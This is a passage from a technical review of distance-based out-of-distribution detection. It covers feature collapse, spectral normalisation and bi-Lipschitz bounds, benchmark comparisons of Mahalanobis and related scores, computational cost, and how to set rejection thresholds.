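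This happens because the network is trained to predict labels. Only the position along the line between the two classes helps with that, so the classification loss does not encourage the network to keep any other information. Weight decay shrinks any weight that doesn't reduce the loss, and losses that pull each class into a tight cluster directly penalize differences within a class. A classifier should discard much of this information, since a cat is still a cat in different lighting, but the discarded information may be what distinguishes an unfamiliar input.

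Some objectives reward collapse more explicitly. Deep kernel learning puts a Gaussian process on top of learned features. Its training objective includes a penalty proportional to log det(K + σ²I), where K holds the kernel scores between training examples and σ² is the noise variance. For two examples with kernel score k, the determinant is (1 + σ²)² − k². With σ² = 0.01, the logarithm is 0.02 when the examples are far apart (k = 0) and −3.2 when they nearly coincide (k = 0.99), so moving training features together lowers the penalty. If the network does this by ignoring the directions in which unfamiliar inputs differ from the training data, the features of those inputs also end up close to the training features.

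Test accuracy alone can't detect collapsed features. *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022) shows this with networks that have the same accuracy on the two-moons problem, even though one has collapsed features. Van Amersfoort and colleagues make the same point about the likelihood of test labels, which is also measured only on ordinary inputs.

### Neural collapse and the covariance estimate

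Neural collapse is a different phenomenon with a similar name. It concerns the features of the training examples themselves. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied networks that continue training after they classify every training example correctly. They found four related changes:

- The features of each class converge to their class mean, so the spread within classes becomes negligible.
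- The class means, measured from the overall mean, become equally long and as far apart in angle as possible.
- The weights of the linear head line up with those class means.
- The head's decision becomes the same as picking the nearest class mean.

*MahaVar* notes that full collapse takes prolonged training, but that many networks show the trend well before that.

Mahalanobis scoring divides by the spread within classes, so it runs into trouble as that spread vanishes. In the limit, the shared covariance Σ is zero and has no inverse. Before the limit, uniform shrinkage would be harmless. If every deviation from the class mean became ten times smaller, the squared distance of a fixed outlier would become a hundred times larger, but the ranking of inputs would not change.

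In practice, new examples don't collapse as far as the training examples. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) shows this for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and reports several settings where more collapse on the training data goes with worse test performance. Suppose the standard deviation in each of 512 directions is 0.01 for training examples and 0.1 for new examples of the same class. The average squared Mahalanobis distance from the class mean, computed with the training variance, is 512 for the training examples and 51,200 for the new ones.

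A threshold chosen on held-out data corrects for the overall level of the score, but not for how the score weights different directions. If the training variance is 10⁻⁶ in one direction and 10⁻⁴ in another, the score weights the first direction a hundred times more heavily, even if new examples vary equally in both. Estimating the covariance Σ from held-out examples would avoid this, but would require setting aside labelled data.

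Neural collapse does not describe where unfamiliar inputs land, but it can make them easier to spot. When the class means are equally spaced, an ordinary input is close to one mean and about equally far from all the others. *MahaVar* uses this pattern by measuring the variance of an input's distances to the class means.

### Short feature vectors

Unfamiliar inputs often produce short feature vectors. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Multiple Semantic Label Representations* (2018) found that output vectors were shorter for misclassified and out-of-distribution images than for correctly classified ones. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang and others, 2023), which studies networks that drift towards a constant prediction, found that later layers produced shorter vectors as inputs became more unusual.

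A likely reason is that cross-entropy training lengthens the feature vectors of training images, because longer vectors give larger logit gaps. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) gives this explanation but warns that unrecognisable or adversarial images can also activate a network strongly. The 2023 paper also found that adversarial changes lengthened the vectors, as did impulse noise added to photographs of faces. In Müller and Hein's tests, natural photographs from outside the ImageNet classes tended to have longer vectors than ImageNet images.

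When an unfamiliar input produces a short feature vector, a linear head becomes less confident, because its logits are weighted sums of the features and, apart from the bias terms, shrink with them. In a distance-based head, a short vector can still fall within a class's normal range. Suppose a class has its mean at (10, 0) and its vectors vary mostly in length, with a standard deviation of 5 along the first axis and 0.5 along the second. The zero vector is then only 2 standard deviations from the mean, while the vector (10, 3) is 6 away.

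Gillis and Spadon (2026), in *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles*, describe a similar failure in a detector whose linear outputs are trained towards zero on ordinary data. If ordinary features lie along the first axis, such an output measures the second coordinate. An ordinary vector (10, 0.5) then gets an outlier score of 0.5, while an unfamiliar vector (0.3, 0.3) gets only 0.3. Dividing by the vector's length changes the scores to 0.05 and 0.71, so the unfamiliar vector correctly scores higher. On four networks, this correction raised the AUROC for outliers similar to the training images by 0.16 to 0.18. But on one of them it lowered the AUROC for house numbers from 0.79 to 0.30, because on that network the vector's length distinguished house numbers from ordinary images.

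*Feature Space Singularity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2020) bases a detector on the observation that the features of out-of-distribution inputs concentrate around a single point. It treats inputs whose features land close to that point as outliers, the reverse of the usual rule that distant inputs are outliers.

### Limiting how much a network can shrink distances

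A bi-Lipschitz map neither shrinks nor stretches distances by more than fixed factors:

L₁‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ L₂‖x − x′‖

for all inputs x and x′, with L₁ greater than zero. The lower bound rules out feature collapse, since inputs that are far apart must have features that are at least L₁ times as far apart. It also rules out the switched-off ReLU, for which φ(1,000) = φ(2).

Residual networks offer a simple way to get both bounds. A residual block computes h(x) = x + g(x), where g is the learned part. Suppose g stretches distances by at most a factor c, with c below 1. By the triangle inequality,

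‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ ‖x − x′‖ + ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≤ (1 + c)‖x − x′‖

‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≥ ‖x − x′‖ − ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≥ (1 − c)‖x − x′‖

*Invertible Residual Networks* (2018) uses this argument to show that such blocks can be inverted. In a stack of L blocks the factors multiply, so the whole stack has L₁ = (1 − c)^L and L₂ = (1 + c)^L.

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020) applied the result to uncertainty estimation in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*. Their method, the spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP), combines bounded residual blocks with a Gaussian process head. It uses spectral normalisation to bound g. A weight matrix W stretches distances by at most its largest singular value, and ReLU never increases distances, so controlling that value is enough. After each training step, the method estimates the largest singular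 value λ and, if λ exceeds c, replaces W with cW/λ. If λ = 3 and c = 0.9, for example, it multiplies every weight by 0.3.

The lower bound soon becomes too weak to be useful. With c = 0.9 and L = 10, the bounds are

L₁ = 0.1¹⁰ = 10⁻¹⁰ and L₂ = 1.9¹⁰ ≈ 613

A CIFAR image has 3,072 pixel values between 0 and 1, so two images can be at most √3,072 ≈ 55 apart. Even at that distance, the bound guarantees only that their features differ by at least 5.5 × 10⁻⁹. With c = 0.1, the distance between features must be between 0.35 and 2.6 times the distance between inputs, but each block can then do little more than copy its input.

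A network can reach these bounds if each block uses g(x₁, x₂) = (0.9x₁, −0.9x₂), which satisfies the constraint. After ten blocks, the network has multiplied x₁ by 613 and x₂ by 10⁻¹⁰. In a head that uses Euclidean distance, x₂ would have almost no effect, even though the map is bi-Lipschitz.

### Bounds above 1

Most implementations don't satisfy the condition that c is below 1. *probly* runs SNGP with a bound of 6.0 on each weight matrix. Van Amersfoort and colleagues used 3 for their DUE method, the smallest value that didn't noticeably reduce accuracy. Once c reaches 1, the lower bound disappears, because g(x) = −x is allowed and gives h(x) = 0 for every input.

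Batch normalisation can also break the bounds on how much the network changes distances, because it multiplies each channel by a learned factor divided by the channel's standard deviation. Van Amersfoort and colleagues found that 95% of these multipliers exceeded 1 in networks trained without spectral normalisation, with the largest around 12. SNGP bounds only the convolutions, and Liu and colleagues say that an adjustable c is useful partly because batch normalisation and dropout rescale the network anyway. DUE also bounds the batch normalisation layers, which restores the upper bound for the whole network but not the lower one.

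### Why fewer dimensions cannot preserve all distances

A stricter constraint would not make the guarantee hold for ordinary image classifiers, because they reduce the number of dimensions. The Wide ResNet in DUE turns the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR image into 640 features. Smith, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?*, proved that no map from n dimensions to fewer than n can be bi-Lipschitz.

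The case of two input dimensions and one feature shows why. When a point moves halfway around a circle of radius 1,000, it swaps places with the opposite point, so the difference between their feature values changes sign. If the feature varies continuously, that difference must be zero somewhere along the way. Two inputs 2,000 units apart therefore have the same feature value, and a larger circle gives a pair even further apart. The Borsuk–Ulam theorem extends this to any number of dimensions. If a continuous map reduces the dimension, every sphere in the input space has two opposite points with the same features.

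Smith and colleagues' proof uses a related theorem, Brouwer's invariance of domain. The lower Lipschitz bound would make the map one-to-one and the upper bound would make it continuous, but the theorem implies that there is no continuous one-to-one map from n dimensions to fewer.

Liu and colleagues had written that a network can approximately preserve distances even after a large reduction in dimension. The two claims are compatible, because real photographs may occupy a small, low-dimensional part of the space of all images, and a map can preserve distances within that part while collapsing others. This is less reassuring for outlier detection, because an unfamiliar input may lie outside that part.

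Smith and colleagues also searched for collapsed pairs directly. Starting from an image, their algorithm takes many small random steps and removes from each step the component that would change the distance in feature space. On CIFAR-10, it moved images by 4.47 units while their features moved by 0.89 with c = 0.9 and by 0.71 with c = 6. The tighter bound, c = 0.9, made collapsed pairs slightly harder to find but didn't prevent the search from finding them.

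### What convolutional networks preserve

These networks may still preserve the distances that matter for natural images, even if they can't preserve all distances. Smith and colleagues argue that convolutional residual networks tend to keep differences in coarse structure, or low spatial frequencies. A convolutional network shrinks an image by dropping pixels at regular intervals, which keeps coarse structure but can make two images identical if they differ only in fine detail.

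They proved that a residual block with c below 1 preserves low-frequency distances up to a constant factor, provided that the difference between the two inputs is mostly low-frequency. For a whole network, that condition has to hold at every layer, which they couldn't prove. In their tests, the condition held for 66% to 86% of the original images, depending on the dataset, but for fewer than 20% at some later layers.

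The conclusion often held even when the condition was not met. With c below 1, the learned part g reduced low-frequency distances in every case Smith and colleagues tested, as the argument requires. With bounds of 3 to 9, or with no spectral normalisation at all, g still reduced these distances in every case on CIFAR-10 and at least 85% of cases on FashionMNIST, but in only 55% to 69% of cases in the first block on MNIST. Smith and colleagues saw networks with loose bounds converge to this behaviour during training and had no theoretical explanation for it. The CIFAR-10 result also suggests that spectral normalisation may not be what preserves these distances.

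This is only a tendency, because some of the collapsed pairs from the search differed by low-frequency changes. When Smith and colleagues enforced the condition by blurring the features after every block, the search no longer found low-frequency pairs, but accuracy fell a lot.

### Does the constraint cause the gains?

*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* repeats the usual account, in which spectral normalisation keeps unfamiliar inputs far from the training data in feature space, so that SNGP's head can assign them high uncertainty. The most dramatic evidence for such constraints comes from van Amersfoort and colleagues, who report that one deep kernel method separated CIFAR-10 from house numbers with an AUROC of 0.959 with the constraint and 0.498 without it, which is no better than chance. But the unconstrained version used VGG-19, which has no residual connections,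 and the constrained one used a Wide ResNet, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of spectral normalisation.

Two groups kept the architecture fixed and changed only the normalisation. The table reports AUROC or AUPR, the area under the precision–recall curve. Like AUROC, AUPR is higher when outliers are ranked above ordinary inputs, but it also depends on how common outliers are in the test set.

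| Test | Measure | Without | With |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liu and colleagues: CIFAR-10, house numbers | AUPR | 0.976 | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | AUPR | 0.887 | 0.905 |
| CIFAR-100, house numbers | AUPR | 0.876 | 0.923 |
| Chatbot requests | AUROC | 0.941 | 0.969 |
| Smith and colleagues: CIFAR-10, house numbers | AUROC | 0.956 | 0.917–0.941 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | AUROC | 0.902 | 0.868–0.897 |

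Liu and colleagues found a benefit in every test with a Gaussian process head, though on CIFAR-10 it was under 0.02, with a reported margin of 0.01 on each result. Smith and colleagues found no benefit on CIFAR-10, and their results on house numbers vary too much between runs to tell the settings apart. Only bounds below 1 satisfy the theory, and on CIFAR-100 these gave an AUROC of about 0.87, clearly worse than 0.90 with no bound.

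Other work on images also finds that the bound has little effect. *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles* (2024) trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with and without a bound of 3. For an ordinary single network, the AUROC on house numbers was 94.1% with the bound and 94.5% without it. The paper adds that ablations of Deep Deterministic Uncertainty showed the same. *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) found that combining residual connections with a Lipschitz constraint reduces feature collapse, but attributes most of the reduction to the residual connections. Training the network to reconstruct its input, another proposed remedy, did not prevent collapse.

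Gillis and Spadon conclude that detection depends on the quality of the features, not on bi-Lipschitz conditioning. Adding spectral normalisation and a residual connection to a small network raised the AUROC of an ensemble of linear heads for detecting house numbers from 0.68 to 0.74, but worsened the detector based on vector length. Networks trained to resist adversarial changes are smoother, yet in their tests these networks detected house numbers less well than a standard network. The robust networks were also less accurate on ordinary images, so that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of smoothness either.

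The most direct test of the mechanism uses tabular data instead of images. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) took the inputs of 13 real datasets and generated the targets from known distributions, so they could calculate how uncertain a model should be at each point. They trained eight kinds of model with spectral normalisation, with strong weight decay, or with neither. Weight decay was a control to check whether any form of regularisation would have the same effect.

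Spectral normalisation made feature distances follow input distances more closely in all eight methods, while weight decay barely changed this. In the four methods that estimate uncertainty from a single network's features, spectral normalisation raised the rank correlation with the true uncertainty by about 0.1, and weight decay raised it by at most about half as much. The ensembles did not improve, and one other method got worse.

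For two of the four methods that improved, the gain was larger where distance preservation had risen more, as the usual account predicts. The other two showed no such relation. The proposed mechanism therefore appears to be real in some settings. However, these datasets have between 4 and 21 input variables, so a network doesn't have to discard dimensions as an image classifier does, and straight-line distance between inputs is more meaningful than between images.

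### Pixel distance and meaning

Even features that preserve pixel distances perfectly would preserve the wrong distances if pixels are a poor guide to meaning. If an image consists of black and white vertical stripes, each one pixel wide, shifting it sideways by one pixel changes every value from 0 to 1 or back. In a 32 × 32 colour image, this shift moves the image by a Euclidean distance of 55, the largest possible, though a viewer would hardly notice. Replacing a 5 × 5 patch could add a small object, but it changes at most 75 values and moves the image by less than 9. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) raises the general objection that a bi-Lipschitz constraint depends on a fixed distance measure, which is hard to choose for high-dimensional data.

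A lower bound strong enough to keep unfamiliar images visibly apart also stops the network from discarding shifts and lighting changes, which a good classifier needs to do. Loosening the bound enough to allow this, as with 10⁻¹⁰, makes it guarantee almost no separation.

Liu and colleagues reply that the constraint usually leads a network to preserve meaningful distances rather than pixel distances. They argue that the upper bound keeps meaningless pixel changes from altering the features too much, and the lower bound keeps meaningful changes from altering them too little. But the proof uses the same distance throughout, and spectral normalisation controls Euclidean distance. The proof doesn't extend the bounds to a distance based on meaning, so this reply rests on how networks behave in practice.

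The low-frequency account of Smith and colleagues partly explains this. Blurring turns both striped images into the same grey, so a network that preserves only coarse differences need not respond to the shift. The account doesn't explain changes in lighting, however. Brightening every pixel by 0.2 is a purely low-frequency change, and it moves the image by 11, further than the new object did.

Input distance can also miss unfamiliar inputs when the individual measurements are meaningful. Wizgall and colleagues trained models on 11 chemical measurements of white wines and tested whether their uncertainty was higher for red wines. The Mahalanobis distance of the raw measurements separated the two colours with an AUROC of 0.982, and no model beat it. The researchers then selected white and red wines with the same distribution of distances from the training data. On these wines, a version of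 SNGP fell to 0.547, close to chance, while an ensemble of networks reached 0.666. A classifier trained on labelled examples of both colours reached 0.954, so the measurements still distinguished them, mostly through unusual combinations of values. The matched test had only about 134 wines of each colour and covered a single kind of shift.

*Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) instead calls for distance in feature space to reflect the semantic distance between inputs, and proposes an empirical check. The developer trains the network without part of the training data, then checks that the withheld examples don't get the same features as the rest. Unlike a Lipschitz bound, this check can use differences that matter to people, but it covers only the kinds of unfamiliar input that the developer thought to withhold.

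## How do these methods compare in independent tests?

No distance-based detector wins consistently in independent tests. The ranking changes with the network, the training data and the kind of outlier. Plain Mahalanobis distance performs among the best on some large pretrained transformers but close to chance on some ResNets. The evidence is also uneven, because nearly every benchmark includes Mahalanobis scores, while few include DUQ and none includes harmonic loss.

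### Recent comparisons

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, compared 22 outlier scores on VGG-13, a convolutional network trained from scratch, and a vision transformer (ViT) fine-tuned from pretrained weights. They trained the networks on CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet and two versions of CIFAR-100. They took outliers from six other image datasets and sorted these datasets into near, mid and far groups by distance in CLIP's feature space. In each setting, the top group consisted of the best score and any others that a statistical test could not distinguish from it.

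On VGG-13, scores computed from the logits did best on near outliers. On mid and far outliers, the top groups often included CTM, a distance-based score that uses the angle between a feature vector and a class's typical feature vector. On the ViT, the best-performing scores were mostly those that measure how much of a feature vector lies outside the main directions of the training data.

Mahalanobis++, which rescales feature vectors to length 1, beat the plain Mahalanobis distance in 93% of the VGG-13 comparisons and 61% of the ViT comparisons, but it rarely reached a top group. But on ImageNet, it was the best score in 34% of comparisons, more than any other score, while the plain distance was best in 6%. For catching mistakes on ordinary images, simple scores based on class probabilities did best on both architectures.

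Janiak and colleagues compared existing scores on 12 ImageNet transformers before testing their own variant. The table gives the FPR95, averaged over five outlier datasets, for all 12 networks and for two that show how much the ranking varies. The ViM score combines the logits with the part of the feature vector outside the main directions of the training data.

| Score | All 12 networks | CLIP, fine-tuned | ViT-L, fine-tuned |
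| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax confidence | 52.7% | 49.0% | 44.8% |
| Nearest neighbours | 40.1% | 32.5% | 34.3% |
| ViM | 38.2% | 30.0% | 25.0% |
| Mahalanobis | 37.2% | 33.5% | 25.3% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 37.2% | 32.5% | 26.9% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 36.0% | 27.8% | 28.2% |

All the distance-based scores clearly beat softmax confidence on average. Normalisation helped on 10 of the 12 networks, but the average gain was only 1.2 points, compared with 7.6 points in the inventors' test on 44 networks. Those 44 included convolutional networks and Swin transformers, many of which gained a lot, so the choice of networks may explain much of the difference.

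### OpenOOD and NINCO

Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, OpenOOD v1.5, has been a common reference since 2023. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 three times and used a pretrained ResNet-50 for ImageNet. The table gives AUROCs for near outliers, which resemble the training images, and for far ones. CIDER trains the network to form well-separated classes on a sphere, and ASH prunes and rescales the features before computing a score from the logits.

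| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax confidence | 88.0% | 90.7% | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| Mahalanobis, one layer | 84.2% | 89.7% | 55.4% | 74.3% |
| Mahalanobis, several layers | 60.4% | 73.9% | 49.7% | 67.5% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.8% | 92.2% | 77.0% | 86.4% |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.6% | 93.0% | 71.1% | 90.2% |
| CIDER | 90.7% | 94.7% | 69.0% | 92.2% |
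| ASH | 75.3% | 78.5% | 78.2% | 95.7% |

The plain Mahalanobis distance did worse than softmax confidence in all four columns, while the relative version did slightly better in all four. CIDER's results suggest that training for separated classes can help on far outliers without helping on near ones. ASH was the best of these methods on ImageNet and among the worst on CIFAR-10.

The multi-layer Mahalanobis detector did far worse here than in the original tests by Lee and colleagues, probably in large part because Zhang and colleagues tuned and tested it on different outliers. The *MahaVar* paper has since reported that its own method gets the best results on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet under the OpenOOD protocol.

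Some of the outlier datasets contain images that are not outliers. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (*In or Out?*, 2023) inspected 400 random images from each of the common outlier datasets for ImageNet. They found objects from ImageNet classes in 59.5% of the images from Places, 25.6% from Textures and 41.6% from SSB-hard, one of OpenOOD's two near datasets for ImageNet. A detector that rejected every true outlier and accepted 95% of images showing ImageNet objects would still accept about 40% of SSB-hard, and the benchmark would count all of those images as errors.

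They therefore built NINCO, a set of 5,879 images in 64 classes, and checked each image by hand to make sure it contained no ImageNet objects. The best single detector on NINCO was the plain Mahalanobis distance with a ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger dataset with about 21,000 classes. With other networks, the plain distance often did worse, while the relative distance worked well with all of them.

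Even the best detector failed on particular classes. It accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, which the network often took for sea lions, and 84% of the doughnuts, which the network took for bagels. On at least 21 of 26 networks, the plain and relative Mahalanobis distances each failed several of 17 tests that used simple synthetic images. With one convolutional network, the plain distance accepted every all-black, all-white and all-grey image, which is a practical problem because a broken or covered camera can produce such images.

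### Why the pretrained network matters

In tests by Müller and Hein, the plain Mahalanobis distance accepted 58.2% of NINCO images with SwinV2-B but only 31.3% with a ViT, even though SwinV2-B is more accurate on ImageNet (87.1% against 84.5%). The score assumes that the classes are Gaussian with a shared covariance, and the ViT's features fit that assumption much better.

Müller and Hein measured how far each class's variance departs from the shared variance, averaged over all directions. The average squared relative deviation was 0.26 for SwinV2-B and 0.05 for the ViT. The SwinV2-B features also had far more extreme values than a Gaussian would produce. Normalising these features reduced the variance deviation to 0.12. It also reduced the share of NINCO images accepted to 31.3%, the same share as for the ViT without normalisation.

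Janiak and colleagues looked for a property of the ordinary data that would predict detection. They multiplied two numbers:

- **Local dimension:** roughly, the number of independent directions in which neighbouring feature vectors differ.
- **Spectral slope:** how quickly the logarithm of the variance within classes falls from one principal direction to the next.

Networks with a lower product tended to have better detection. With a steep slope, some directions have very little variance and therefore a very large weight in the score. The correlation is across networks, so it doesn't show that changing either number would improve a given network.

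The training loss also affects the results. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that training VGG-13 with a loss that lets the network abstain moved the Mahalanobis distance into some of the top groups for detecting far outliers. Evidence conflicts on whether making classes more compact helps OOD detection. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier cite work by Harun and others in which stronger neural collapse improved detection, but *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) concludes that centre loss, which also compacts classes, makes it worse.

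### Gradual shifts

Most benchmarks test whether a detector can separate two datasets. In practice, the data often change gradually, for example as fog thickens or a camera lens gets dirty, and the user needs to know when the predictions become unreliable. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* calls an uncertainty estimate calibrated if it tracks the model's performance as the data shift. Calibration more commonly means that predictions made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

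Good OOD detection doesn't imply calibration in this sense. Suppose fog reduces a classifier's accuracy from 95% to 94%, while blur reduces it to 60%. A distance could separate both foggy and blurred images from clear ones perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, and still be larger for the foggy images, wrongly indicating that the classifier is less reliable on them than on the blurred ones.

The study tested DUQ, SNGP, DDU and other methods that estimate uncertainty in a single pass through one network. The baselines were deep ensembles, softmax entropy and Monte Carlo dropout, which averages several passes with randomly chosen units switched off in each. The image classification tests used increasingly corrupted images. The semantic segmentation tests, in which the network labels every pixel, used corrupted street scenes and more realistic changes to scenes from a driving simulator.

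The single-pass methods scaled to these larger tasks and detected OOD inputs well, but their uncertainty was poorly calibrated under both the artificial and the realistic shifts. For some techniques that constrain the features, the strength of the constraint was only weakly related to OOD detection or calibration.

### Ambiguous or unfamiliar

DDU and some other methods are meant to give two separate measures of uncertainty, one for ambiguous inputs and another for unfamiliar ones. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) reimplemented a wide range of methods on ImageNet, including single-pass ones, and found that none produced two estimates that each responded to only one source of uncertainty.

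This result is compatible with DDU's earlier success in separating ambiguous digits from images of clothing, because those two groups are easy to tell apart and ImageNet is much harder. But a user can't assume that the two measures will capture what their names suggest on a new task. Mucsányi and colleagues also found that these specialised tasks were harder than predicting whether the model is right, where the methods' performance was levelling off.

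### Medical images and brain recordings

A Mahalanobis detector can use features from any layer of a network. Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023), in *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, added several kinds of synthetic artefact to medical images and found that the best layer changed with the kind of artefact. A layer chosen to detect one kind may therefore be a poor choice for another. This result contradicts what had been a common view, that one layer, or one combination of layers, works best for all outliers.

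The 2024 survey *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* notes that Mahalanobis methods tend to do well when the context of an image changes and poorly when its meaning changes. In a hospital, they would therefore be better at detecting images from an unusual scanner than images of an unknown disease.

Results are similar for recordings of the brain's electrical activity (EEG). In *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026), Mahalanobis distance beat scores based on the network's predictions when the researchers resampled the signal, shuffled its channels or changed the reference electrode. Mahalanobis distance did worse than chance when they applied a high-pass filter, which removes slow fluctuations.

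### Do distance-based detectors answer the wrong question?

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that better scores can't fix these failures. A feature-based detector tests whether an input's features are far from the training features, but the user wants to know whether the input came from a different distribution. The answers can differ because the network learned its features only to separate the known classes.

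In one example, a ResNet-18 trained on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks) reached 95% accuracy, but its features for dogs, which were not among its training classes, almost entirely overlapped with those for cats. The Mahalanobis distance detected dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

For larger networks, they examined two sources of error. They trained a linear classifier to separate the features of ImageNet images from those of known outliers, which a real detector would not have in advance, and attributed the remaining error to indistinguishable features. They also computed the Mahalanobis distance using only the principal directions that worked best for each outlier dataset, which raised its AUROC by more than 10 points on average. They attributed this gap to irrelevant features, because the ordinary distance includes directions that only add noise.

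The 32 directions that worked best for one outlier dataset made detection clearly worse on others, so a user can't choose directions reliably without knowing what the outliers will look like. Increasing scale improved detection only slowly. With ViT-G/14, a very large DINOv2 network pretrained on internet images, indistinguishable features still accounted for an error of more than 5% on outliers similar to ImageNet.

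A one-dimensional example makes the same point about densities. Suppose ordinary inputs follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and outliers follow one with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Scoring inputs by their distance from the true mean, 0, gives an AUROC of 0.855. Measuring distance from a centre far to the left models the ordinary data poorly but raises the AUROC to 0.921, because the score then ranks inputs from left to right. If the outliers instead come equally from Gaussians at −2 and +2, the misplaced centre's AUROC falls to 0.5, while the true mean still gives 0.855. The best score therefore depends on where the outliers are, which can't be learned from the ordinary data alone.

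The argument is convincing as a limit on what any detector can guarantee, but distances can still be useful, since many of the AUROCs above are around 0.9. Li and colleagues used a linear classifier on the last layer of features, so the error from indistinguishable features that they call irreducible isn't strictly so. A nonlinear classifier, or features from earlier layers, might separate more of the outliers. Their objection also applies to the alternatives, since they found that generative models have similar limits and that adding an "anything else" class works only if its training examples resemble the outliers that appear later.

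Ordinary data may at least help a user choose a detector, though so far this seems to work only between closely related networks. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier trained a predictor on VGG-13 networks. It uses eight measures of neural collapse to recommend a shortlist of detection scores. On ResNet-18 networks, the best score on the shortlist came closer to the best score overall than any single fixed choice did, reducing the shortfall by 55% to 80%. But on 47 ImageNet networks, a random shortlist of the same size did about as well.

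### Cost, memory and retraining

Most of the benchmarks do not measure memory use or computation, so we estimate them from the size of each method. The table assumes a ResNet-50 with 2,048 features, 1,000 classes, 1.2 million training images and single-precision numbers. One pass through the network takes about 4 billion multiplications. Where no better comparison exists, the accuracy column uses the inventors' results on smaller problems.

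| Method | Accuracy compared with a linear head | Extra multiplications per input | Extra memory | Retraining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax confidence | same | none | none | no |
| Mahalanobis, shared covariance | same | 6 million | 25 MB | no |
| Nearest neighbours | same | 2.5 billion | 9.8 GB | no |
| Learned prototypes | higher or lower, depending on the network | almost none | almost none | yes |
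| DUQ | 1 point lower on CIFAR-10 | 1 billion | 4.2 GB | yes, about 5 times as slow |
| DDU | same on CIFAR-10 | 4 billion | 16.8 GB | yes |
| Ensemble of five | 1 point higher on CIFAR-10 | 16 billion | 0.4 GB | yes, five networks |

The Mahalanobis distance needs the fewest computing resources of the methods that measure distance without retraining. Its memory use doesn't depend on the number of training images, because it stores only the class means and one covariance matrix. A nearest-neighbour detector compares each input with individual training examples, which can become computationally demanding for large datasets, according to *ReMaD*. A search index reduces the number of comparisons, but according to *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026), it needs maintenance whenever the reference data change.

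The overhead of DUQ and DDU grows in proportion to the number of classes, so it would be a hundred times smaller with ten classes than with ImageNet's 1,000. DDU would need more training images per class than ImageNet has.

### Setting a threshold

The usual way to set a rejection threshold uses ordinary examples that played no part in training the network, estimating the centroids or choosing the detector's settings:

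1. Compute the outlier score of each held-out example.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Choose a false-alarm rate, such as 5%, and set the threshold so that 95% of the scores fall at or below it.
4. Reject any new input whose score is above the threshold.

With 999 held-out examples, the threshold would be the 950th lowest score. If a new input comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. Fifty of those places are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is 5%. This holds for any scoring method, even a bad one, and doesn't require Gaussian features.

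The 5% is an average over possible held-out sets. The true rate for a particular set typically differs from 5% by about 0.7 percentage points if the set has 999 examples, and by about 2 points if it has 99.

Setting a threshold to accept a fixed share of ImageNet images does not limit how many outliers it accepts. Müller and Hein set it to accept 95% of ImageNet images for every network. The plain Mahalanobis distance then accepted 19.7% of outliers with one large transformer and 95.5% with a ResNet-50 trained by a contrastive method. The detector was useless with the ResNet-50 because it accepted outliers about as often as ImageNet images.

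False-alarm rates can also differ greatly between classes, which an overall rate does not show. With SwinV2-B, the plain distance rejected ordinary images from only 634 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. If every class had the same false-alarm rate, the rejections would have come from roughly 900 classes. Setting a separate threshold for each predicted class can make the rates more similar, but it requires many more held-out examples.

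The guarantee on the false-alarm rate no longer holds when the ordinary data change. A new camera or a different hospital can raise the scores of inputs that the network still classifies correctly. Zhang and colleagues tested this by counting corrupted and restyled images of known classes as ordinary, and every current approach they tried performed poorly. Checking the false-alarm rate on recent data would reveal the problem, but only if someone labels enough of the rejected inputs to tell which were ordinary.
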